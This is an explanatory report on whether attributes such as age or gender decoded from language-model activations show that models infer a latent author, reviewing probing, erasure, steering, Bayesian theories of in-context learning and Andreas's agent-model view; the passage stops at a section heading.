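# Whether decodable author attributes show that language models infer a latent author

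## What is decoded, and what would count as inferring an author

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and text usually carries traces of whoever wrote it. Researchers have found that a simple classifier can often recover a writer's age, gender or education from the numbers inside such a model as it processes their text. They disagree about whether the model infers what sort of person wrote the text and uses that to make predictions, or whether the numbers just preserve the wording, from which anyone, or a simple word-counting program, could make the same guess.

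A person might send a chatbot three messages, about waking at four in the morning, a knee that hurts on the stairs and a present for a grandson, without ever mentioning an age. A classifier that receives only the chatbot's internal numbers, and none of the words, could still return "older adult". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined similar published classifiers for Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta. Those classifiers had picked the right one of four age groups in 98% of test conversations. Importantly, the conversations were synthetic, with language models playing the users.

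### Activations, probes, erasure and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to answer a user's messages as an assistant. The resulting chat model still writes its reply one token at a time.

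A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in one small Llama model and 32 in Mistral-7B. At each layer and each position, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the total after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities. In Mistral-7B, that total is a list of 4,096 numbers at every position, none of them labeled with an attribute such as "age".

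A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe for a two-way property, say older adult or not, multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. With four age groups, the probe has four sets of weights and converts the four sums into probabilities. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on conversations whose users' ages are known, then scores the probe on conversations not used for fitting. If it does well on those, the property is decodable. The method came out of work on grammar. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers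 tested whether a layer's activations could be used to predict syntactic categories or sentence length, and Yonatan Belinkov reviewed its promises and shortcomings in 2022.

The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations, and this lets researchers intervene as well as read. Erasure removes whatever part of the activation lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

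The product $w \cdot h'$ is now zero, so the probe returns the same probability, $\sigma(b)$, for every text. A different probe may still decode the attribute from the rest of the activation, so practical erasure methods repeat the step many times with newly trained probes.

Steering adds a direction instead, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ can be the probe's weights $w$, or the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts. If $v = w$, the probe's sum rises by exactly $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, which always moves its output toward "older adult". Because this shift follows from arithmetic alone, the experiment is informative only if the model's words change too.

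### Four claims that share one word

Researchers who have an accurate probe tend to write that the model "represents" the user's age. That word can cover at least four claims:

1. The attribute can be decoded from the activations.
2. The activations hold more about the attribute than the wording gives away.
3. The model uses the attribute in producing its output.
4. The model infers a source that has the attribute, and predicts from that inference.

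These don't follow a strict order. A model could use an attribute that it derived directly from the vocabulary, even if its activations held no information beyond the wording.

An attribute is decodable if a probe predicts it accurately on unseen data, provided the researcher checks that the probe has not simply memorised its examples, which can be done with control tasks that use random labels. But accuracy depends heavily on the data and can be far below 98%. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) covers conversations with real users. When the researchers asked the chat model Kimi directly to classify the users in one collection, it scored 50.5 for age, 58.6 for gender and 33.0 for education, on a scale that here works much like percent correct. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 52.8, 49.8 and 59.7. Linear probes on two other model families generally beat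 such baselines, though only in some of the later layers.

A language model computes its activations from the text, so in the information-theoretic sense they cannot contain anything about the user that the text lacks. They can, however, make hard-to-read information easy to read. A test of what activations add to the wording therefore needs a baseline, the accuracy that surface wording alone allows, and looks for probe accuracy between that baseline and the best possible score. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares probes for authorship information across base and further-trained versions of six model families, uses four such baselines. Two count short runs of letters or words, one uses 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and one is a probe on the input tokens before the network has processed them.

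For the Llama-2-Chat probes, Garg built the floor from counts of short runs of words and letters. It scored 0.92 to 0.98 across age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which left almost no room for improvement, and the stronger set of published probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. The role-played users were meant to give their attributes away, so a test on such data can't settle the question. Probes can pass this kind of test on other data. Earlier researchers trained probes to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tried them on statements about Spanish–English translation. Wording learned from the number statements did no better than chance on the translation statements (0.49, where chance is 0.50), while the probes scored 0.97.

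Probes can decode an attribute that the model doesn't use, so testing for use requires changing the activations, by erasure or steering, or changing the prompt, and observing the output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), prompts to a small Llama chat model ended with a male or female name as a sign-off. Probes recovered the name's gender with an accuracy of up to 0.717, against 0.50 by chance, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs. The prompt's linguistic register did affect them, and probes decoded it much more strongly. Someone who saw only the results for names might have concluded that the model represents its user's gender and expected its answers to differ accordingly.

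Interventions on activations also have limits as evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model's output stays the same after information is erased, the model may hold a second copy of that information. They also note that a steering vector may work through pathways that have little to do with the mechanism under study.

A model can use a feature without inferring an author. Suppose the word "grandson" activates a feature that makes the reply more courteous. Erasing the feature would make the reply less courteous, so the model uses it, but nothing in this example requires the model to represent a person with an age. If the model did infer a person, different kinds of evidence (an old-fashioned spelling, a pension, a film from 1962) should all shift the same estimate of the author's age. That estimate should affect many later predictions, not just the tone, and it should change when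 the user explains that she is fifteen and writing on her grandmother's behalf.

The tests relevant to source inference track a model's guesses over time and across questions, sometimes comparing them with those of an ideal reasoner. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* is an early example. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from the interaction. They performed poorly compared with an optimal Bayesian model and did not improve as they received more information about the user. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but the test design is suitable for studying source inference.

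### Author, user and character

"Author" is ambiguous because it can refer to any of three parties. The first is the writer of a document, whose next words the model predicts. The second is the user of a chatbot, who writes the messages the model reads and replies to. The third is the character in whose voice the model writes, usually a helpful assistant, though a prompt can specify another, such as a retired farmer.

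Estimating an author's age helps a base model predict the next word of an essay, because older and younger people write differently. Estimating a user's age helps a chat model only to the extent that a good assistant would answer an older person differently, and for many questions, such as how to convert miles to kilometres, it wouldn't. A chat model might still estimate its user's attributes because it learned to do so as a base model, when it had to predict every speaker in a transcript. This is a guess, but it would make it unsurprising if the model didn't use some of the attributes that can be decoded from it.

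Theories that models infer a source are mostly about authors of training text, but most of the recent evidence is about users of chat models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "user model" for the inferences a model makes about the person it is talking to. In one simple example, a user mentions liking the gym and lifting heavy weights. When made to fill in a Wikipedia-style information box about that user, the model completes the gender field with "Male". The model can evidently infer gender when the format demands it, but this doesn't show that it does so when the user only wants a training plan.

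Evidence on authors exists but tends to be indirect. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from a research mentoring programme in the winter of 2023–4, showed that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about the writers of human-written essays when asked directly. The project examined the model's answers, not its activations. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, used activations to predict traits such as a writer's empathy and distress. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a document generally worked best. Some of their models had a special architecture that maintains a separate state for the writer. This state was rarely the best predictor by itself, though adding it to the others improved the results. Ordinary language models have no separate state for the writer, so if they keep track of an author,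 they must do it in the same activations they use for everything else.

Results about characters a model is told to play are easy to mistake for results about users. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B prompts that assigned it a demographic identity and compared its predicted survey answers with those of real Americans. In certain small components of the model, the arrangement of demographic groups tracked how far the groups really differ in opinion, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error, so the model contained information that barely affected its output. The study involves no inference about an author, because the prompt stated the identity.

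### Harding's three conditions

The rest of this report uses Harding's (2023) standard for when decodable information amounts to a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding took conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and worked out how to test them on neural networks. Under this standard, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

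A probe that is accurate on unseen data is enough to meet the information condition. To test for use, Harding describes an idealised erasure. It must reduce what every plausible probe can read about the property, since nobody knows how the later layers read it, and leave other properties roughly unchanged. To show use, the output must then get worse in the expected way. In an example that Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If erasing grammatical number leaves the two at 50% each, the model was using number. If the model now gives "was" 99%, its performance has also dropped, but this is no evidence that it was using number. Similarly, if a chatbot uses a user's age, erasing that information should make it less sure about choices that depend on age. If the erasure makes the chatbot worse at arithmetic, the researcher has erased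 something else.

The corresponding test for misrepresentation is to find an input on which the system fails, push the activation towards the true value of the property, and see whether the output improves. A probe's mistake is not enough to show that the model has misrepresented the property, because the probe may classify the fifteen-year-old as an older adult while the model treats her as a fifteen-year-old throughout.

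Harding calls the conditions building blocks and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Philosophers disagree about the last one, misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three to a network that judges sameness, and treats misrepresentation as part of the explanation of its wrong answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not include them. Whether or not dropping it is right in general, the condition is worth keeping for inferred authors. A model that tracks wording and a model that tracks people will behave alike when a retired teacher writes like a retired teacher, but differently when the wording suggests a different kind of person from the actual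 writer.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave chat models synthetic conversations full of stereotypical cues and found that the models inferred demographic attributes from them. For several groups, the inference persisted even when the user explicitly identified with a different group. One could describe this as a false belief about the user, or equally as a response to stereotyped wording that involves no belief about a person, since such a belief ought to give more weight to the person's own statement than to a hint.

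We cannot use Harding's conditions by themselves to choose between these descriptions, because they apply to any property of an input, including "sounds like an older adult". A model could carry information about how old a text sounds, use it, and sometimes get it wrong, without inferring anyone. To support the claim that a model infers a source, the test has to use the person's actual age as the true value, and the output has to improve when the researcher corrects the model's information about age towards that value. With a base model and a real document, the probability the model gives to the author's next word is a clear measure of improvement. A chatbot's reply to an older user has no such measure, so each experimenter has to decide what a better answer would have been.

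## The view that prediction is Bayesian inference over sources

The simplest reason to expect a latent author inside a language model is that knowing who is writing helps to predict the next word. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turns the same idea into a mathematical theory of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. The hidden sources in the theory are "concepts" rather than authors. A concept is roughly a kind of document, such as the short biographies on Wikipedia. The mathematics doesn't depend on that choice, so the hidden source could also be a kind of writer.

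### The best prediction is a weighted average

The theory treats training text as a mixture. For each document, chance picks a source $s$ with probability $p(s)$, and that source then produces the text. Someone who sees only the text so far, $x$, should predict the next token $y$ by working out what each source would write next, then weighting the answers by how probable each source now is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(y \mid s, x)\, p(s \mid x), \qquad p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, p(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(x \mid s')\, p(s')}$$

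The weights $p(s \mid x)$ are the posterior, and the second equation, Bayes' rule, gives their values. (Xie and colleagues write an integral in place of the sum, because their concepts may vary continuously.)

Suppose there are two equally common types of writer. The first type uses "colour" with probability 0.08 and the second, who mostly spell it "color", with probability 0.02. These figures are far too high for real text, but they keep the arithmetic short. Once "colour" appears, the probability of the first type is

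$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.08}{0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = 0.8$$

Suppose the first type writes "lorry" next with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.001. Before "colour" appeared, the best estimate of the probability of "lorry" was $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0055$. Afterwards it is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.0082$. The two words are unrelated in meaning, so one makes the other more likely only because both depend on who is writing. If word choices are independent given the writer's type, a second "colour" raises the probability of the first type to 0.94 and that of "lorry" to about 0.0095.

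Training pushes a model towards these numbers without anyone telling it who wrote what. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the short proof. For any fixed text so far, the average penalty is lowest for a predictor that outputs the true probabilities of the next token, and if the text comes from a mixture, those are the probabilities in the formula above. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write the average penalty $L$ of any predictor $Q$ in terms of the Bayesian predictor $B$:

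$$L(Q) = L(B) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \,\|\, Q)\right]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$'s probabilities are from $B$'s and is zero only when they agree. So on text from the mixture, a model's excess loss equals its divergence from the Bayesian prediction.

### Xie and colleagues' theorem

Few-shot prompts don't look like training documents. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Biographies typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main difficulty is to prove that the posterior still settles on the right source when no source would normally write such a text.

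To answer this, Xie and colleagues let each concept define a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which every state emits a token and then gives way to another state at random. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving between states. A prompt consists of $n$ independent examples, each $k$ tokens long, all from one concept $\theta^*$, with a separator such as a line break between them. The theorem has several conditions:

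- The language model reproduces the training distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in the training mixture, and it gives the prompt a probability above zero.
- The separator does not strongly favour one concept over another.
- The examples begin in roughly the way that text after a separator begins in training.
- The concept is distinguishable from every rival concept $\theta$:

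$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up, token by token, how differently the two concepts predict an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. If the left side is larger, each new example counts against the rival concept on balance, and the rival's weight relative to $\theta^*$ shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In the limit, the model's most probable answer is the right one and no predictor makes fewer errors.

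Some rival concepts may be too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the inequality. Xie and colleagues show, under further assumptions, that the resulting excess error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because concepts that are hard to tell apart make nearly the same predictions. Applied to authors, this means that distinguishing between two kinds of people who write alike does little to improve a model's predictions, however different they are in other respects.

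### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues then built GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) generated from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use a component called attention to draw on all earlier positions in the text. LSTMs, an older design, read one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. Both completed prompts more accurately when the prompts had more examples (up to 64) or longer ones (up to 10 tokens).

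The researchers also removed one ingredient at a time, and the results support the idea that the mixture of concepts matters. When they trained a transformer on a single concept, extra examples in the prompt stopped helping. Training on random transitions also failed, even though the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so variety alone is not enough. The model also failed on prompts from five concepts it hadn't seen in training. A predictor that averages over stored sources should fail on such prompts, because the right source isn't among those it averages.

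Other results fit the theory less well. The figures below are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each. The loss is the average penalty on unseen documents of the same kind as the training documents.

| Network | Parameters | Loss | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
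| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The last three networks predict ordinary documents about equally well, yet their accuracy on prompts differs by up to 15 points. The theorem rules out such differences by assuming a perfect fit, but real networks fit only approximately, and a small average error can hide large errors on rare kinds of text. The LSTM's lead may come from its similarity to a hidden Markov model. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) also cites evidence that transformers learn some of these processes less well than recurrent networks do. Rearranging the same four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, although a reasoner who knew the examples were independent would have ignored their order.

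### From the prediction to the mechanism

A program could contain the rule "after 'colour', give 'lorry' a probability of 0.0082". It would predict "lorry" exactly as well as the Bayesian calculation does, without storing the 0.8 or any types of writer. Measuring its predictions after "colour" therefore could not show which of the two methods it used.

A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that such rules don't scale. With 20 telltale words, each present or absent, a table needs over a million entries. A running total does the same job with 20 weights:

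$$\log \frac{p(s_1 \mid x)}{p(s_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(s_1)}{p(s_2)} + \sum_i \log \frac{p(x_i \mid s_1)}{p(x_i \mid s_2)}$$

Each "colour" adds $\log 4$ to the total, and the total determines the posterior. A network with limited capacity that has to handle new combinations of words would benefit from learning something like this. The reply is therefore a decent argument for a compact summary of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the summary is about an author. In this example the summary is a weighted count of words, which is the kind of score that a word-counting classifier computes, and Garg used such classifiers as the baseline for probes of user attributes. One could call the total a belief about the writer or a measure of how British the vocabulary is, and the numbers would be the same.

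Agarwal and colleagues designed one of their tasks to rule out lookup tables. Each sequence showed a transformer examples from a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such pairings and training used 100,000, so the network could not have memorised them. Its predictions still came very close to the exact Bayesian ones. But in this task the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives equal probability to each output not yet used. A network can make this prediction by tracking which outputs have been used, without representing any complete pairing. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function the network computes from inputs to outputs.

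De Finetti's theorem might seem to supply the missing latent variable. It applies to infinite sequences that are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same items is equally probable. Any such sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a hidden parameter once and then drawing every item independently given that parameter. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) starts from this theorem and suggests that in language the latent variable might be the "meaning" of a paragraph. It analyses prediction as two "implicit" steps, inferring the latent variable and then predicting from it.

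The theorem holds whatever produced the sequence, however. Imagine a program that counts the ones and zeros it has printed so far and prints another one with probability

$$\frac{\text{ones} + 1}{\text{ones} + \text{zeros} + 2}$$

The program contains two counters and no coin, but its output has exactly the same distribution as tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. Describing the program as inferring a coin's bias will never lead an observer to a wrong prediction, but the description is not evidence that the program contains a coin.

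Text isn't exchangeable, since shuffling the words of a sentence usually ruins it, so *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies de Finetti's representation to a transformer only if the transformer's predictions are exchangeable. But any language model is trivially a mixture over sources if every possible document counts as its own source. Its posterior is then a weighted list of the documents that begin with the text so far. The claim that a model infers the source of a text is therefore empty unless someone specifies the possible sources in advance. Limiting them to a few kinds of writer would make the claim a real hypothesis, because it would restrict how the model's predictions can vary with the preceding text.

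The word "implicit" can therefore have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a model's predictions match those of someone who had inferred the source. Xie and colleagues' theorem can establish only this, because they assume a model that fits the training distribution and then study that distribution. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) also uses the weak sense, recovering an implied prior and posterior from a trained transformer's predictions alone. In the strong sense, the model computes a quantity that varies with the posterior and uses it in later steps to predict. Only this sense concerns activations, so a probe's reading could be evidence of an inferred author only in the strong sense.

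### When trained transformers match the Bayesian predictor

Even the weak claim might be false of real networks. Since 2025, researchers have tested it quite precisely on artificial data, where they can calculate the correct posterior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest problem, each sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns with different proportions of colours. They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor calculates how likely it is that the balls came from each of the $D$ training urns. The generalising predictor allows for any proportions, which amounts to counting the colours seen so far and adding a small constant to each count.

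Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of urns, a network often generalised first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns but requires a more complex solution, which networks adopt more slowly. They modelled each transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks. After they fitted three constants for each setting, the average closely matched the transformers' outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression, 0.92 agreement in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

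Some earlier researchers called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the urns the network was trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is optimal under a different prior, and that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This is reasonable, but it makes the label "Bayesian" less informative about whether language models infer a latent author. Only the memorising predictor identifies a source from training, while the generalising predictor uses counts. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both predictors without examining the networks' internals.

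*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the internal mechanisms of two-layer transformers trained on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. These are random processes in which each symbol, here one of ten, depends only on the one before it. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise which chain had produced a sequence. With more, they first learned to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copy the statistics of what had followed. If training continued, recognition could eventually replace copying, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains. The two mechanisms are quite different, but each comes close to a Bayesian predictor, recognition for the training chains and copying for new chains of the same general type.

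A network can copy without identifying a chain. A network that recognises chains encodes every neighbouring pair of symbols and averages these encodings over the whole sequence into one list of numbers, the "task vector". It then combines that vector with the current symbol to make its prediction. Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted as if it were reading chain B. Their linear decoders also indicated that the vector encoded the posterior over chains, not the raw transition frequencies. This is inference over sources in the strong sense, and the best evidence so far that a transformer can learn it from next-token prediction alone. The work also gives a reason not to assume that transformers make this inference, because the same design learned to predict well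 without it when trained on more varied data.

An author type, such as older adults, is more like a class of sources than a single source, since no two members write identically. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether transformers can infer a class. Half of their sequences showed examples of a rotation, a rule that adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. The other half showed examples of an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. After three examples that all fit one rotation, the correct posterior probability of the rotation class is 0.995. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to infer the class well when its input contained the numbers themselves, and its implied class probabilities were off by 0.04 on average.

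Dalal and colleagues then gave the numbers new arbitrary labels in every sequence, with a key at the start. The correct answer is the same in any labelling, but the network failed completely, with an average error of 0.92 in the class probability. A model 112 times larger predicted hardly better. The network failed because it couldn't combine the key with the arithmetic. It succeeded when the arbitrary labels stayed the same throughout training, and also with changing labels when the class was defined by a relation that needs no arithmetic, such as a rule that undoes itself when applied twice. So a transformer may miss a source that the evidence clearly identifies if it hasn't learned to extract that kind of evidence. Frontier language models showed the right qualitative pattern on these tasks, but their calibration error was roughly 55 times that of the purpose-trained network, though Dalal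 and colleagues could measure this gap only approximately.

Feder and Urbanke set a harder test for the weak claim by predicting how transformers would behave in unfamiliar conditions. They calculated the expected results from the Bayesian predictor, using only the family of training sources and the prior. In one test, they scrambled the symbols so that the source no longer belonged to the training family. The Bayesian predictor should then keep losing 2.237 bits per token however long the text, and the transformer lost 2.309. In another, the source consisted of two independent parts, and they changed one or both midway. Changing both should have added 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as changing one, and the measured increase was 0.350. When they trained four-layer models on three families of source without revealing which one had produced a sequence, the models came within about 0.005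 bits of the Bayesian mixture after four tokens. Models needed more layers and more training to learn hidden structure.

These matches are impressive, but the networks had at most 26 million parameters and the alphabets at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because there is then no Bayesian predictor to imitate. Web text may well be such a case, since it contains duplicated pages and its mix of writers changes. Feder and Urbanke also write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", and the "lorry" rule illustrates the same gap.

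Inferring the source may not make a network predict better. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, compared ordinary transformers with modified ones that had to compress the examples into a small summary before seeing the question. On data like the training data, the ordinary transformers did slightly better, if anything. On unfamiliar data, the modified ones had no general advantage. The correct latent variable could often be decoded from their summaries, but the later part of the network had not learned to use it properly, even though the network was built to rely on it. When the researchers supplied the true prediction rule, performance on unfamiliar data improved significantly.

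### What the view predicts about activations

In its strong sense, the Bayesian view implies that a model's activations should distinguish writers only insofar as their differences affect upcoming text. A probe should recover age more accurately from a conversation about music or retirement than from a page of algebra, which writers of any age would continue in much the same way.

The information in the activations should also be graded. In the two-type example, the posterior equals $\sigma$ of the log odds, and a linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. If the model stored the log odds along some direction, a probe could recover the posterior, which is 0.8 after one "colour" and 0.94 after two. Different clues that support a type of writer equally strongly should move the activations equally far in that direction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*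 (2026) starts from a similar expectation that a model will compress its context into a "belief" about the latent source. But finding a tidy geometry of such beliefs isn't enough. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the best-known probes to recover such a geometry came without a causal test. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) directly tests whether language models update as Bayesian reasoners must, but it looks at outputs, not activations.

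Replacing the stored posterior should make "lorry", "petrol" and "queue" more likely together, just as Gibson and colleagues' networks switched to all of chain B's behaviour at once.

A failed search would be hard to interpret, because a transformer can look back at the earlier text. An LSTM has to carry forward everything it will use, but a transformer could gather the evidence about the text's author again at each position, or spread it over several layers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, ran into a related problem in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They found a direction that tracked how uncertain the model was about its next token. Removing it destroyed the local pattern but did not specifically damage the model's Bayesian-like behaviour, so they call the direction a readout of uncertainty rather than a bottleneck in the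 computation.

These predictions apply most directly to base models. The argument from loss holds only if training rewards accurate prediction of text from the mixture, and a chat model's further training often rewards something else, such as answers that people prefer. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a chat model keeps the inferences about writers it made as a base model.

The mathematics also doesn't require a source to be a person. It could be a gardening forum, a newspaper's house style or a template for customer complaints. If most of the forum's members are over sixty, a probe can read age from the activations of a model that has inferred only "gardening forum". Moving from a source to a person with an age requires a further assumption. Jacob Andreas makes one in his theory by treating sources as agents with beliefs and goals.

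## The view that language models are models of agents

What people write depends on what they believe and want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a good predictor of text will therefore come to represent those beliefs and wants. He claims that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then shape the model's output much as a person's state of mind shapes what they write.

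Andreas claims that models have beliefs and goals only in some contexts, and only in the sense that a robot's motion planner has them. These beliefs belong to the simulated writer of the text at hand. A model trained on authors who contradict one another has no particular reason to encode a belief of its own about what they dispute. Models also often fail to infer the writer. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them in childhood.

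### What beliefs and desires add to a source

Andreas borrows a standard description of agents from philosophy. An agent has beliefs $B$ about the state of the world and desires $D$, which rank possible future states. Together they produce an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

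A language model receives only the utterances. This view still treats text as coming from a mixture of hidden sources, but each source now has parts, such as beliefs, that allow predictions a bare label does not. Suppose a model produces the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone in the training data has argued for this, so the model cannot rely on a familiar source. To continue plausibly, it has to infer what else a person with this belief would probably believe. An inferred state of mind should therefore predict what the writer would say on topics not yet in the text, including for combinations of beliefs that are rare or absent in training.

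Separating an author's beliefs from their desires also matters. A seller who thinks a used car is sound and one who knows it is faulty might write the same advertisement, but they would write different letters to a friend about the car.

Andreas's theory is about beliefs, desires and intentions, so it doesn't directly predict that a model represents a writer's age, gender or education. A model might still represent these attributes because they would be useful clues to what the writer believes and wants.

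### The encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas illustrates the theory with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions (for instance, that cats are mammals), B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions that he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them without any information about the authors.

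Of the new articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of held-out articles. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state from A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

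The probe's accuracy was close to the maximum possible. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, then one in 32 O-type articles will open with five A propositions by chance, and another one in 32 with five B propositions. After five tokens, these articles look the same as those by A-type or B-type authors, so accuracy can't exceed 47/48, or 97.9%. But a reader could reach the same ceiling by tracking only whether any A propositions and any B propositions had appeared so far. In this world, inferring the author's beliefs is equivalent to tracking those two facts.

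The network had to learn on its own which propositions go together, and the intervention shows that it used what it had learned. But it had seen thousands of articles by each type of author, so a label that only identifies the source would explain the results equally well. These authors also have no goals, since they only list facts.

### The findings Andreas reads as support

For real text, Andreas relies on three earlier studies, one each for intentions, beliefs and desires.

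In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number in its state predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that number at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of generated reviews. Andreas treats the number as the model's inference about whether the reviewer intends to praise or criticise. The number may equally be a running measure of how favourable the wording is.

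Belinda Li and colleagues studied transformers reading text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Linear probes recovered the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. After the researchers edited the model's representation of a beaker to mark the beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the model tracks the situation a text describes. But in these texts, what the narrator believes and what is true in the story are nearly always the same, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model represents the narrator's mind.

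The study of desires used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. It answered 58% truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The Professor Smith prompt stated the speaker's goal outright, so the model didn't need to infer it. Andreas concedes that all three studies show only narrow aspects of a writer's state, not general-purpose representations of beliefs and goals.

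### Truthfulness as a test of whether models group authors

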